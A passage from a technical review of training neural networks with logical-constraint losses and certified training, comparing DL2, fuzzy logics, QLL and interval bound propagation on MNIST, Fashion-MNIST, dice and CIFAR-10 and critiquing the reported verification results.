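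The update moves each weighted gradient toward its target. With α = 0 the targets are equal, and at the example scores the weights would settle near 1.58 for cross-entropy and 0.42 for DL2. With the fuzzy loss instead of DL2, they would settle near 1.13 for cross-entropy and 0.87 for the fuzzy loss. A larger α gives more weight to the loss that is decreasing more slowly.

This is unhelpful when the constraint contradicts the labels, because GradNorm treats a logical loss that cannot fall as a slow task and keeps increasing its weight. The division in step 2 can also cause problems. An untrained classifier tends to give similar outputs for every image, so its loss for standard robustness may start close to 0. A signed loss can make the ratio negative, and a negative number raised to a fractional α has no real value.

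Lagrangian or primal-dual training asks a different question of the user: how much violation is acceptable, rather than how much a violation should cost. The goal is to minimise the prediction loss subject to a logical loss of at most c. Training alternates between a step on the network's weights, which lowers the prediction loss plus λ times the logical loss, and a step on λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (logical loss − c)).

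The weight λ rises while the logical loss exceeds c and falls when the loss is below c. With η = 0.01, c = 0.1 and a logical loss stuck at 1.1, λ grows by 1 every 100 steps. With DL2 and c = 0, λ can never fall, because the loss is never negative. The scale of the logic still matters. With c = 0, multiplying the loss by ten makes λ rise ten times faster and makes the gradient from each unit of λ ten times larger.

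In the example with the contradictory label, λ would rise until x and y are equal, so the constraint would completely override the label. If no network can satisfy the constraint, as when overlapping input regions require two different labels, λ grows without limit and the prediction loss becomes negligible by comparison. Even when the constraint can be satisfied, the usual guarantees assume a convex problem. Training a neural network is not convex, so λ and the weights may cycle instead of converging.

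Li and colleagues tested Nandwani and colleagues' 2019 primal-dual method, with mixed results. On the CIFAR-100 groups, one version raised constraint satisfaction from 48.5% to 69.2% on one type of network but lowered it from 63.0% to 57.5% on another. When they trained a network to read handwritten formulas with only 2% of the data labeled, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.5%, but satisfaction of a grammar rule fell from 64.0% to 62.5%.

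The paper's own method removes λ by treating violations as random noise with a standard deviation s. Apart from a small correction, an example with logical loss μ adds ln s + μ²/(2s²) to the training loss, so 1/(2s²) acts as the weight. The best s² is the average of μ² over the data (the paper prints the average of μ, apparently a misprint). Substituting it leaves half the logarithm of that average, plus a constant. Rescaling the logical loss therefore doesn't change the gradient. But the gradient of a logarithm grows as its argument shrinks, so training pushes hardest to reduce violations when those that remain are tiny.

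### Meeting "if A then B" by making A false

None of these methods controls how the network satisfies a constraint. An implication holds whenever its premise is false, and networks often learn to satisfy it that way, which Li and colleagues call shortcut satisfaction. In the experiment with unlabelled sixes, where the rule was "if the upside-down image is a 9, the image is a 6", DL2 networks satisfied the rule without ever predicting a 6.

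Their remedy gives each part of an "or" its own weight. For "not A or B", the loss is

τ × loss(not A) + (1 − τ) × loss(B),

and training adjusts τ between 0 and 1 along with the network. In their test this raised overall accuracy to 98.8%, and the premise was false for only 49.7% of the sixes, compared with 91.3% under DL2. But τ moves toward whichever part has the smaller loss, and Li and colleagues prove that the final loss is the smaller of the two. A false premise therefore still gives a loss of 0. The method can steer training away from the shortcut, but the shortcut remains a perfect solution.

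Takemura and Inoue (2026) repeated the experiment in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, using 10,000 training samples and five epochs and averaging over ten runs. Their own method represents the rules as a matrix. DeepStochLog, an older system, combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Upside-down six not read as 9 | Six read as 6 |
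|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| Matrix method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |

This time Li and colleagues' method also took the shortcut. This shows that the method is sensitive to the training setup, but it does not refute the original result, because five epochs may have been too few for τ to settle.

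Takemura and Inoue credit their success to an encoding that forces each statement to be nearly true or nearly false, but their formulas don't support this. For a rule "if A then B", where A and B have truth values a and b, the violation is max(a − b, 0), the same as one minus the Łukasiewicz implication. It is 0 whenever b is at least a, including when both are 0. Otherwise, reducing it lowers a as strongly as it raises b. A more likely reason for the success is that every unlabelled training image was a six, so raising the truth value of the conclusion was always correct. The results were also weaker in other tests. The matrix method recognised 42.4% of the sixes on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, and 65.6% of the nines on MNIST when those were the unlabelled digit.

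Reporting how often each premise is false reveals shortcuts. Flinkow and colleagues reported this for a two-rule constraint on MNIST. Under the first rule, if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the correct one must have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The second rule swaps "even" and "odd". Since about half the digits are even, each premise should be false roughly half the time.

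| Training | "Even" premise false | "Odd" premise false | Constraint security | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.75% | 55.54% | 25.18% | 91.43% |
| DL2 | 16.97% | 90.52% | 72.39% | 91.50% |
| Gödel | 94.45% | 94.96% | 89.47% | 91.66% |
| Goguen | 70.45% | 59.58% | 48.27% | 91.00% |
| Reichenbach | 0% | 100% | 99.94% | 91.10% |

The Gödel network usually keeps both totals below 0.6, which makes both rules true. The Reichenbach network has the best security and almost normal accuracy, but it gives the even digits a total of at least 0.6 on every image, including images of odd digits. (The paper's prose swaps the two groups.) The rule then allows the odd digits at most a quarter of the probability between them. A picture of a 3 may still get the right label, but with at most 25% confidence, and prediction accuracy does not measure this low confidence.

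On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.83% without the logical constraint and fell to between 13% and 19% with five of the eight logics, even though the networks had first trained on data alone for ten epochs. The constraint had ten rules, one for each class, such as "if 'cat' has a probability of at least 0.1, 'dog' must score at least as high as 'frog'". Flinkow and colleagues explain that the networks lowered the probability of the correct class to make the premise of its rule false. At least one premise always remains true, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 0.1. However, a network can still assign most images to a few classes whose rules it satisfies, which is consistent with an accuracy not far above guessing.

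Blocking the gradient from reaching the premise would prevent the shortcut, but it would also prevent legitimate corrections, such as lowering the score for "raven" when an object is clearly not black.

Changing the specification can help with a related problem, in which the network satisfies the rules by learning the wrong concepts. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on pairs of digit images with only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets every sum right. Their method recognised 41.1% of the digits. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 makes the correct reading the only solution, but this did not ensure that training found it. Accuracy rose only to 68.3%, and reached 99.5% after two more sums were added.

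### The accuracy cost on MNIST

The standard-robustness experiment in *General Framework* shows how much task accuracy can drop. Flinkow and colleagues allowed each output to change by at most 0.05 when each pixel changes by at most 0.3. They used GradNorm to set the loss weights and searched for violations with 20 PGD steps and 30 restarts.

| Measure | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
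| Prediction accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Mistakes on the 10,000 test images | 70 | 304 | 1,373 |
| Constraint accuracy | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Constraint security | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

DL2 offered the better trade-off here, since the two logics reached almost the same security. The researchers' earlier MNIST experiment, with limits of 0.4 on the pixels and 0.1 on the outputs, favoured fuzzy logic, which had about 13 points more security than DL2 and 2 points less accuracy. Both experiments used GradNorm and the same two rules for comparisons, so the ranking evidently depends on the limits or on other details of training.

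GradNorm may not fully equalise the logics, because it adjusts the total gradient of each loss but not how a logic divides that gradient among examples. With a limit of 0.05, the fuzzy loss's gradient is about 30 times larger for a change just over the limit than for a change of 0.5, while DL2's gradient is the same for both.

Part of this trade-off may be unavoidable. If images of two different digits differ by at most 0.6 in every pixel, their input regions overlap. At a shared point, the outputs must be within 0.05 of those for each image, so the outputs for the two images can differ by at most 0.1. The network can still label both correctly, but the average probability it gives the correct labels cannot exceed 0.55, while minimizing cross-entropy favors higher probabilities.

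### Which run counts as the best

For each method, Flinkow and colleagues reported MNIST results from the epoch among the last ten with the highest product of prediction accuracy, constraint accuracy and constraint security. Leaving constraint accuracy out of the product would not change the order of the reported results, with DL2 at 0.90 and fuzzy logic at 0.80.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the criterion decides the winner:

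| Criterion | Best logic | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest security | Łukasiewicz | 18.66% | 99.97% | 97.07% |
| Accuracy × security | Gödel | 58.94% | 65.08% | 86.08% |
| Product of all three | Goguen | 52.50% | 97.65% | 79.65% |
| Highest security without losing accuracy | DL2 | 65.54% | 78.23% | 61.69% |

Flinkow and colleagues say they chose the best logic by accuracy × security, but they mark Goguen as the best, which fits the product of all three metrics. Gödel's figures are also suspicious. The constraint held at more of the attacked points than of the random ones, so the attack did not find the worst inputs. The Gödel implication gives no gradient for its premise, so the attack probably could not make false premises true.

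Multiplying accuracy by security also implies a trade-off that few users would choose. Starting from the MNIST baseline, doubling security from 0.49% to 0.98% would make up for halving accuracy from 99.3% to 49.65%. Setting a minimum accuracy in advance avoids such trade-offs.

Picking the best of several epochs favours methods whose scores fluctuate. If one logic's product stays at 0.85 while another's alternates between 0.80 and 0.88, the second ranks higher despite its lower average. The team also chose the epoch on the test set, which makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic. Using separate validation data would remove that bias. In their 2026 ranking, Flinkow and colleagues multiply prediction accuracy by verified satisfaction instead of constraint security, so a weak attack can no longer improve a logic's position.

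## Whether training with logical losses raises verification rates

Most of the evidence so far comes from attacks, which can show that a network violates its specification but cannot prove that the network satisfies it. Only a few studies ran a verifier on networks trained with logical losses. Their results suggest that such training can raise verification rates considerably, but the gain varies widely with the logic, the property and the size of the input region.

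Earlier sections described two of these studies. In Casadio and colleagues' tests, training with DL2 could greatly raise the verified rate for standard robustness, but the benefit depended heavily on which definition of robustness they trained for. In Kessler and colleagues' drone study, DL2 training enlarged the region in which a verifier could prove one property, but the region was still smaller than the researchers had aimed for.

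The experiment by Ślusarz and colleagues does not belong in this group, although their abstract mentions an empirical study in neural network verification. They trained a two-layer MNIST network with a loss that Vehicle generated from a robustness specification, and varied the weight of this loss relative to cross-entropy. They measured constraint satisfaction on randomly sampled inputs, and their conclusion states that they did not attempt to verify networks. The MNIST baseline in the opening section showed that satisfying a constraint on random samples is weak evidence that a network can be verified.

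### One property at five region sizes

Flinkow and colleagues trained small MNIST networks on data alone, with DL2, or with fuzzy logic. The property was strong classification robustness, which requires the true digit's score to be at least 3.0 for every image within ε = 0.4 of the original. They used raw scores because the verifier, Marabou, did not support softmax. They ruled out standard robustness because it involves two runs of the network. That seems too strict, since the output for a fixed test image is a constant, and Casadio and colleagues had already checked standard robustness with Marabou.

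Each network had two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters, followed by layers of 16 and 10 units. Marabou checked 500 test images at five values of ε, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The paper reports verified queries as a share of those that finished in time. The table below instead gives counts for all 500 images, in the order proved / violated / timed out.

| ε | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
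|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 / 196 / 109 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.35 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 117 / 228 / 155 | 84 / 225 / 191 |
| 0.4 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

Training with logical losses raised the number of proofs at ε = 0.2 from 3 to 384 with DL2 and 368 with fuzzy logic. Prediction accuracy fell from 96.50% to 93.07% with DL2 and 94.87% with fuzzy logic. But at ε = 0.4, the value used in training, Marabou found violations around more than half of the images for both logics.

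Leaving out the timeouts makes the rates look better. At ε = 0.2, DL2's rate is 93.0% of the finished queries but 76.8% of all the images. How timeouts are counted also affects the comparison between the logics. At ε = 0.4, the published rates are 20.5% for DL2 and 9.2% for fuzzy logic, but Marabou found slightly fewer violations in the fuzzy network, and it found almost the same number in both networks at every other ε. DL2's higher rate comes from Marabou finishing more queries on its network. The DL2 network may be easier to verify without being any safer, and even that is uncertain without a reported spread between training runs.

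### Four constraints and five training runs

For their 2026 paper on quantitative linear logic (QLL), Flinkow and colleagues tested more logics on more constraints. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and 340 photographs of dice (272 for training and 68 for testing). Each photograph shows three faces of a die, and the network has to identify all three. For each method they planned five training runs of 100 epochs with different random seeds. They then used Marabou to check a random subset of the test images, again with 30 seconds per query.

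The main results cover four constraints:

- Classification robustness: the true digit keeps the highest score.
- Clothing/footwear: a piece of clothing scores higher for its own label than for any kind of footwear, and the reverse.
- Exactly one: the network predicts exactly one of each pair of opposite faces.
- Strong classification robustness: the true digit's score is at least 0.7.

The table gives the average percentage of verified images and the standard deviation between runs. "STL" is the paper's name for the Varnai–Dimarogonas connectives. The STL and QLL networks used a softness parameter (ν or p) of 5. A dash means the paper's results include no fuzzy networks for that constraint.

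| Constraint | Data only | Fuzzy logics | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness (MNIST, ε = 0.2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Clothing/footwear (Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1) | 19.0 ± 0.0 | – | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
| Exactly one (dice, ε = 4/255) | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 2.9 to 5.9 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |
| Strong classification robustness (MNIST, ε = 0.1) | 2.0 ± 1.9 | – | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |

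QLL has the highest verification rate on three constraints and ties with STL on the fourth. Prediction accuracy fell modestly, from 97.6% to 96.1% on classification robustness and from 87.4% to 85.2% on clothing/footwear.

DL2 was less consistent. It raised the average verification rate on three constraints, though on clothing/footwear the rise is smaller than the spread between runs. On the dice constraint it did slightly worse than training on data alone. The fuzzy logics did not help on either of the two constraints for which the table gives their results. Training with a logical loss therefore does not consistently raise verification rates, even when the training includes a search for violations.

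The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for clothing/footwear, 97.4% instead of 87.2%. It comes from the appendix, which lists four values of p:

| p | Verified | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 84.4 |
| 2 | 90.4 ± 12.6 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 85.2 |
| 10 | 88.0 ± 11.4 | 85.3 |

Reporting the best of several settings on the test set somewhat overstates QLL's performance, but it does not affect the ranking here, because even the lowest QLL figure is far above the 31.0% for DL2. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that QLL does well because its connectives approach the exact minimum and maximum as p grows. These figures give no sign that being closer to the exact functions helps, since the best setting is also the softest.

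The introduction also claims substantially higher verification rates than any competing logic on every constraint. The tie on strong classification robustness contradicts this, and so do the results for a fifth constraint in the appendix. That constraint only requires that the network never predict two opposite faces of a die. On it, training on data alone gave a verified rate of 12.4%, compared with 82.4% for the best STL setting and 82.9% for the best QLL setting. With both parameters at 5, STL led 73.5% to 69.7%.

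On that constraint, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the baseline in prediction accuracy and in every verification figure, including the spreads. The logical loss evidently had no effect on these networks, presumably because its gradient was zero throughout training. If so, the result reflects how the formula was converted into a number and is no evidence of how well these logics train networks when they do supply a gradient.

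### Violations and timeouts

An image that Marabou did not verify may have a violation nearby, or Marabou may have run out of time. Subtracting the verified and unknown shares from 100% gives the share with a definite violation.

| Constraint | DL2: violated | DL2: unknown | STL: violated | STL: unknown | QLL: violated | QLL: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 63.2% | 26.4% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 24.0% | 30.0% |
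| Clothing/footwear | 32.4% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Exactly one | 90.3% | 6.5% | 85.0% | 4.4% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| Strong classification robustness | 46.6% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

Timeouts cannot explain QLL's lead over DL2. Even if a longer time limit had turned every unknown DL2 result into a proof, DL2 would have verified 36.8%, 67.6%, 9.7% and 53.4% of the images, still less than QLL verified without extra time. On the dice, however, counting STL's unknown results as proofs would raise its rate to 15.0%, just above QLL's 14.7%.

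On strong classification robustness, Marabou found no violations in the STL and QLL networks, and timeouts account for the whole gap between 93.4% and 100%. On classification robustness, the QLL network has a real violation for about a quarter of the images, so no verifier could certify them. Another 30% might pass with more time or a faster tool.

### Attacks that found nothing

The same experiments show how misleading a failed attack can be. In the test of strong classification robustness, the attack on the DL2 networks found no violation around any image, giving them 100% constraint security. But Marabou verified the property for only 24.2% of the images and found definite violations around 46.6%.

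Flinkow and colleagues attacked every network twice, first with the loss of the logic that had trained it and then with QLL's loss. In the table, "possibly safe" is the verified share plus the unknown share, which is the largest share that could be safe.

| Constraint and training | Security, own loss | Security, QLL loss | Verified | Possibly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, DL2 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 53.4% |
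| Clothing/footwear, DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 67.6% |
| Clothing/footwear, STL | 99.8% | 56.2% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| Classification robustness, Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Classification robustness, DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 36.8% |
| Classification robustness, QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Exactly one, QLL | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% | 20.6% |

The choice of attack makes the most striking difference for the Gödel networks. They looked almost perfectly robust when attacked with Gödel's own loss, but an attack with QLL's loss found violations around nearly every image. The paper's main results table mixes the two kinds of attack, using QLL's loss for the baselines and each logic's own loss for the other networks. On clothing/footwear, it therefore compares 35.8% for the baseline with 99.8% for DL2. DL2's figure is 61.8% when it is also attacked with QLL's loss.

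A better attack can also settle some of the verifier's unknown cases. For classification robustness, Marabou's results leave DL2's true share of safe regions anywhere between 10.4% and 36.8%. The QLL attack lowers the upper limit to 23.1%. For QLL the range becomes 46.0% to 67.8%, so the two ranges do not overlap. (This is approximate, since the attack covered the whole test set and Marabou only a subset.)

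On the dice images, the gap between attack and proof is 37 points for QLL and 31 for STL, which contradicts Flinkow and colleagues' claim that the gap is consistently smaller for QLL. Both attacks on the QLL networks used QLL's loss, so the networks were not tested against a different kind of attack. Attacking with QLL's loss missed violations around at least 29% of the dice images.

The older MNIST experiment had the same problem. At ε = 0.4, Flinkow and colleagues reported 100% constraint security for both logics, but Marabou found violations around 283 and 266 of the 500 images. They suggest unsuitable attack parameters as a possible cause, but a flat loss is more likely. All the random inputs they tested satisfied the constraint, and where it is satisfied, both logical losses are zero and have zero gradient. An attack that starts there cannot move, so their doubling of the number of steps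 for testing would not have helped.

Their baseline also had a surprisingly high constraint security of 79.68%. The attack must have missed most of the violations, because Marabou found violations around all 500 images. Their explanation is that a network can satisfy the constraint trivially if the scores of all ten digits are above the threshold, but the baseline did not satisfy the constraint around any of these images.

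### A property that high scores satisfy

The possibility of a trivial solution matters more for interpreting the verified results. When strong classification robustness is measured on raw scores, a class can pass the threshold and still rank last. Adding 5 to all ten of a digit classifier's scores makes the property much easier to satisfy without changing the prediction loss.

STL and QLL both use the signed loss 0.7 − s, where s is the true digit's score. This loss keeps falling as s rises, so training can reduce it indefinitely by raising the scores of all ten digits together, without increasing the prediction loss. DL2 uses max(0.7 − s, 0), which is zero once s reaches 0.7 at the inputs the search finds. The rise from 24.2% to 93.4% could therefore come largely from higher scores for all digits, without the network getting better at telling them apart.

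The baselines show how arbitrary the absolute scores are. In the older experiment, networks trained on data alone passed a threshold of 3.0 at ε = 0.1 on 39% of the digit images. In the newer one, they passed the much easier threshold of 0.7 on only 2.0%, or 16.2% if every timeout is counted as a pass. The networks and training procedures differed, but quadrupling the threshold should make the property harder to satisfy.

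Flinkow and colleagues suggest a stricter version that also requires the other nine scores to stay below the threshold, which would need ten queries per image instead of one. Classification robustness also avoids the problem, because it compares the scores with each other. On that property, training with STL gave a verification rate of zero. The results on classification robustness and clothing/footwear are therefore more useful evidence than the near-perfect rates on strong classification robustness.

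The two experiments also produced different results for DL2, whose networks were verified on 99% of the images at ε = 0.1 in the older one and 24.2% in the newer one. The older network had trained at ε = 0.4, with a different method for balancing the losses and a different search budget. Comparing logics at a single setting may mostly measure how well that setting suits each one.

### Logic, search or adversarial training

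In the 2026 experiments, every network that used a logical loss was trained on inputs that a search had selected for violating the constraint, while the baseline was trained only on the original images. Comparing these networks with the baseline therefore measures the combined effect of the logic and the search.

The experiments lack a control using ordinary adversarial training, which uses the same kind of search but needs no logic. This omission matters most for classification robustness, where QLL has its clearest advantage. QLL's loss for this property is identical to cross-entropy when p = 1, and when p = 5 it is the cross-entropy of scores multiplied by 5, with the result divided by 5. In the running example, the scores become (10, 7.5, 5) and their cross-entropy for the third class is 5.085. Dividing by 5 gives 1.017, which equals the QLL loss. The networks that reached 46.0% had therefore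 essentially undergone adversarial training with rescaled scores, plus the prediction loss on the original images, so standard adversarial training might have done as well.

Adversarial training might also have helped with the clothing/footwear constraint. If "shirt" remains the highest-scoring class for an image of a shirt, it also scores higher than every footwear class. A network that satisfies classification robustness around an image therefore also satisfies the clothing/footwear constraint there. Without an adversarially trained baseline, the experiments cannot show that writing out the weaker constraint was worthwhile.

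The difference among the logics could come from the inner search or from the update to the weights. The failed attacks support Flinkow and colleagues' view that the search needs a gradient even where a constraint holds. If the search cannot find violations in the finished network using a logic's loss, it probably could not find them late in training either.

However, vanishing gradients cannot explain all of the results. STL's loss keeps a gradient when a constraint holds, yet STL did no better than DL2 on clothing/footwear. An attack with STL's own loss also missed violations just as badly. Flinkow and colleagues attribute STL's weakness to its gradient, which can point in a considerably different direction from the gradient of the exact maximum.

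One could test these explanations by using QLL's loss to guide the search and DL2's loss to update the weights, and then the reverse. If DL2 verified as many images as QLL when QLL's loss guided the search, the search would be responsible for the difference. DL2's original search would also be a useful comparison because it minimises the loss of the negated constraint, which does not go flat where the constraint holds. Training a DL2 network with a safety margin, such as a threshold of 2 instead of 0.7, would show how much of the signed losses' advantage comes from pushing past the requirement.

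Flinkow and colleagues also say that their experiments confirm the value of shadow-lifting, but the verified rates do not support this. On classification robustness, training with product logic, which has the property, gave a verified rate of zero, as did training with the fuzzy logics that lack it. STL, which has it in the local sense, also gave zero. On the dice, DL2 has the property and gave 3.2%, while Łukasiewicz logic lacks it and gave 5.9%. They acknowledge that the range of the loss may explain some of the differences they observed.

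### How far the numbers can be trusted

Five runs is a small sample for results that vary this much. DL2's rate on classification robustness averages 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6. Because rates can't be negative, this is possible only if one run reached about 49% and the other four added up to only about 3 points. One DL2 network therefore did about as well as the average QLL network. QLL's more important advantage may be that it reaches such rates more reliably, although its standard deviation is also large, at 23.2.

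Marabou also checked the networks on smaller regions, at half the ε used in training, and the results were steadier. For classification robustness on MNIST, QLL's verification rate rose to 88.2 ± 2.7%, compared with 38.6 ± 40.9% for DL2, 1.4% for STL and 0% for the fuzzy logics and the baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, even at the full ε of 0.2, QLL verified 23.2 ± 9.6%, while DL2, STL and the baseline verified nothing. QLL's advantage on classification robustness is therefore unlikely to be due to the random seeds.

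The dice results are much weaker. QLL's 14.7% on the 68 test photographs is an average of 10 verified images per run, compared with about 4 for training on data alone. Chance could account for this difference of 8.5 percentage points, since the reported spreads imply a standard error of about 5.4 points. QLL's lead over STL is even smaller.

Some of the printed figures also look wrong. The baseline's verified rate on clothing/footwear is 19.0 ± 0.0%, which would mean that five differently trained networks passed on exactly the same number of images. At half the ε, the same networks' verified rates have a standard deviation of 11 points. On the dice, three of the fuzzy logics' results for constraint security cannot be averages over five runs of 68 images. For example, 92.2% could be an average over three runs but not five. The fuzzy logics' verified rates on the dice likewise fit two or three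 runs.

Flinkow and colleagues used the same training settings for every logic, so none received extra tuning, but the settings may still suit some logics better than others. They also proposed QLL, so it would be valuable for another group to repeat the experiments, and they have published their code and data. Capucci and colleagues, whose theory paper shares authors with the experimental paper, cite the experiments as showing that none of the most popular logics turns a low loss into good verification performance. That claim is too sweeping, given STL's 82.4% on the constraint against opposite faces.

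The networks are tiny by current standards. Those for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by one hidden layer. Flinkow and colleagues kept them small so that the verifier Marabou could handle them, and describe the experiments as purely demonstrative. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for training, and 30% of the queries for QLL's classification robustness timed out. It is unclear whether QLL's advantage would carry over to larger networks, where the verifier would leave more cases undecided.

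## Certified training and networks that satisfy constraints by construction

Property-driven training reduces the logical loss at inputs a search has found, so its success depends on the search. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the loss over the whole input region. Another approach adds a network layer that makes certain violations impossible, whatever the weights are.

### Intervals through a small network

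A small network from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, shows how to compute such a bound by hand. The network monitors an object near a car. It receives the object's closing speed v and its angle θ, and returns one score for "report" and one for "ignore":

- q₁ = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) and q₂ = ReLU(v − θ)
- report = q₁ − q₂
- ignore = 0.5q₁ + q₂

The specification requires "report" to score higher than "ignore" whenever v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries the lowest and highest possible values forward, one step at a time. For example, v − θ is lowest when v is 0 and θ is 2.5.

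| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| v + 0.5θ | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| v − θ | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| q₁ | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| q₂ | 0 | 4.5 |
| report | −4.25 | 6.25 |
| ignore | 0.125 | 7.625 |

The violation, "ignore" minus "report", is therefore at most 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875. The true maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two scores as independent, although both depend on q₁. Reaching the bound would require q₁ to be 6.25 and 0.25 at once.

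Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) reduce this error in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* by merging the last layer with the comparison. Here the violation simplifies to −0.5q₁ + 2q₂, which is at most −0.125 + 9 = 8.875. This bound is still somewhat loose, because q₁ is smallest only at v = 0 and q₂ is largest only at v = 5.

PGD approaches the true maximum from below. If it starts at v = 4 and θ = 1, it reaches the corner, where the violation is 6.375. If it starts at v = 1 and θ = 2, it ends at v = 0 and θ = 0.5, where the violation is −0.125 and the property appears to hold. PGD also misses violations in real networks. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, 200 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points found no perturbation that changed the label of an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classifies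 as a two.

By contrast, a negative upper bound proves the property for the whole region (rounding aside). A positive one is inconclusive.

### Why training on the bound costs accuracy

For a layer with weights W and biases b, IBP turns an interval with centre μ and radius r into one with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. These operations have gradients, and bounding the whole network takes about as long as two forward passes.

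Gowal and colleagues set the correct label's score to its lower bound and all other scores to their upper bounds, then compute cross-entropy. In the running example, if each of the scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) could vary by 0.2 within the region, the worst-case scores would be (2.2, 1.7, 0.8), and cross-entropy for the third class would rise from 1.68 to 2.02. They minimise a weighted sum of this worst-case loss and ordinary cross-entropy. To keep training stable, they start with ε = 0 and ordinary cross-entropy alone, then gradually increase ε and shift weight to the worst-case loss.

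Certified training loses accuracy because its bounds are loose. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.9) and its output must be at most 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. The output is always 0.1, but the interval upper bound is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, so training would change a network that already satisfies the property.

The slack can be large for images. If a unit has 784 inputs with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, ε = 0.1 gives it a radius of 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. Smaller weights reduce the radius, but they weaken the unit's response to real differences between images.

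Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that methods based on these loose intervals currently give the best results, even though one would expect tighter bounds to give better networks. Gowal and colleagues' explanation is that the weights adapt during training until the interval bounds become tight.

### Between the two bounds

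Recent methods combine PGD's underestimate with IBP's overestimate. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, with weight α on the IBP loss and 1 − α on the PGD loss. In the car example, applying this average directly to the violation with α = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 8.875 + 0.9 × 6.375 = 6.625.

SABR uses PGD to choose a small box inside the region and propagates intervals through only that box. A box a fifth as wide as the region in each direction could cover v from 4 to 5 and θ from 0.5 to 0.9. Its bound is 6.875, much closer to the true 6.375. Neither result is a guaranteed upper bound for the region, since PGD may miss the worst part, so a verifier must still check the trained network.

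Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods on CIFAR-10 and checked the resulting networks with α,β-CROWN. One of the methods, CROWN-IBP, uses tighter bounds on the network's output. For each method, the table gives the listed configuration with the highest verified accuracy, which is verified satisfaction when the specification is classification robustness.

| Method | Accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Verified, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Verified, ε = 8/255 |
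|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At the smaller ε, mixing the bounds improves both measures considerably, but accuracy is still well below the 92% that Fischer and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks reached. At the larger ε, plain IBP achieves verified accuracy as high as any other method. Progress there has been slow, as Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32% in 2018.

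These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is usual in the field. When they tuned on separate validation data instead, the results at ε = 2/255 were worse for every method.

On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the same study verified about 94% of images for networks with more than 98% accuracy. Training with quantitative linear logic reached 46.0% for the same property at ε = 0.2, which is easier. The comparison is not controlled, because Kaulen and colleagues used larger networks, a different verifier and a time limit ten times as long. Still, the gap is large enough that anyone proposing a logical loss for classification robustness should compare it with certified training.

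### Bounding a logical loss

Interval bounds can be used for more than image robustness. Gowal and colleagues define their method for any linear condition on the outputs, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies it to text, using a region that covers symbol substitutions instead of pixel changes.

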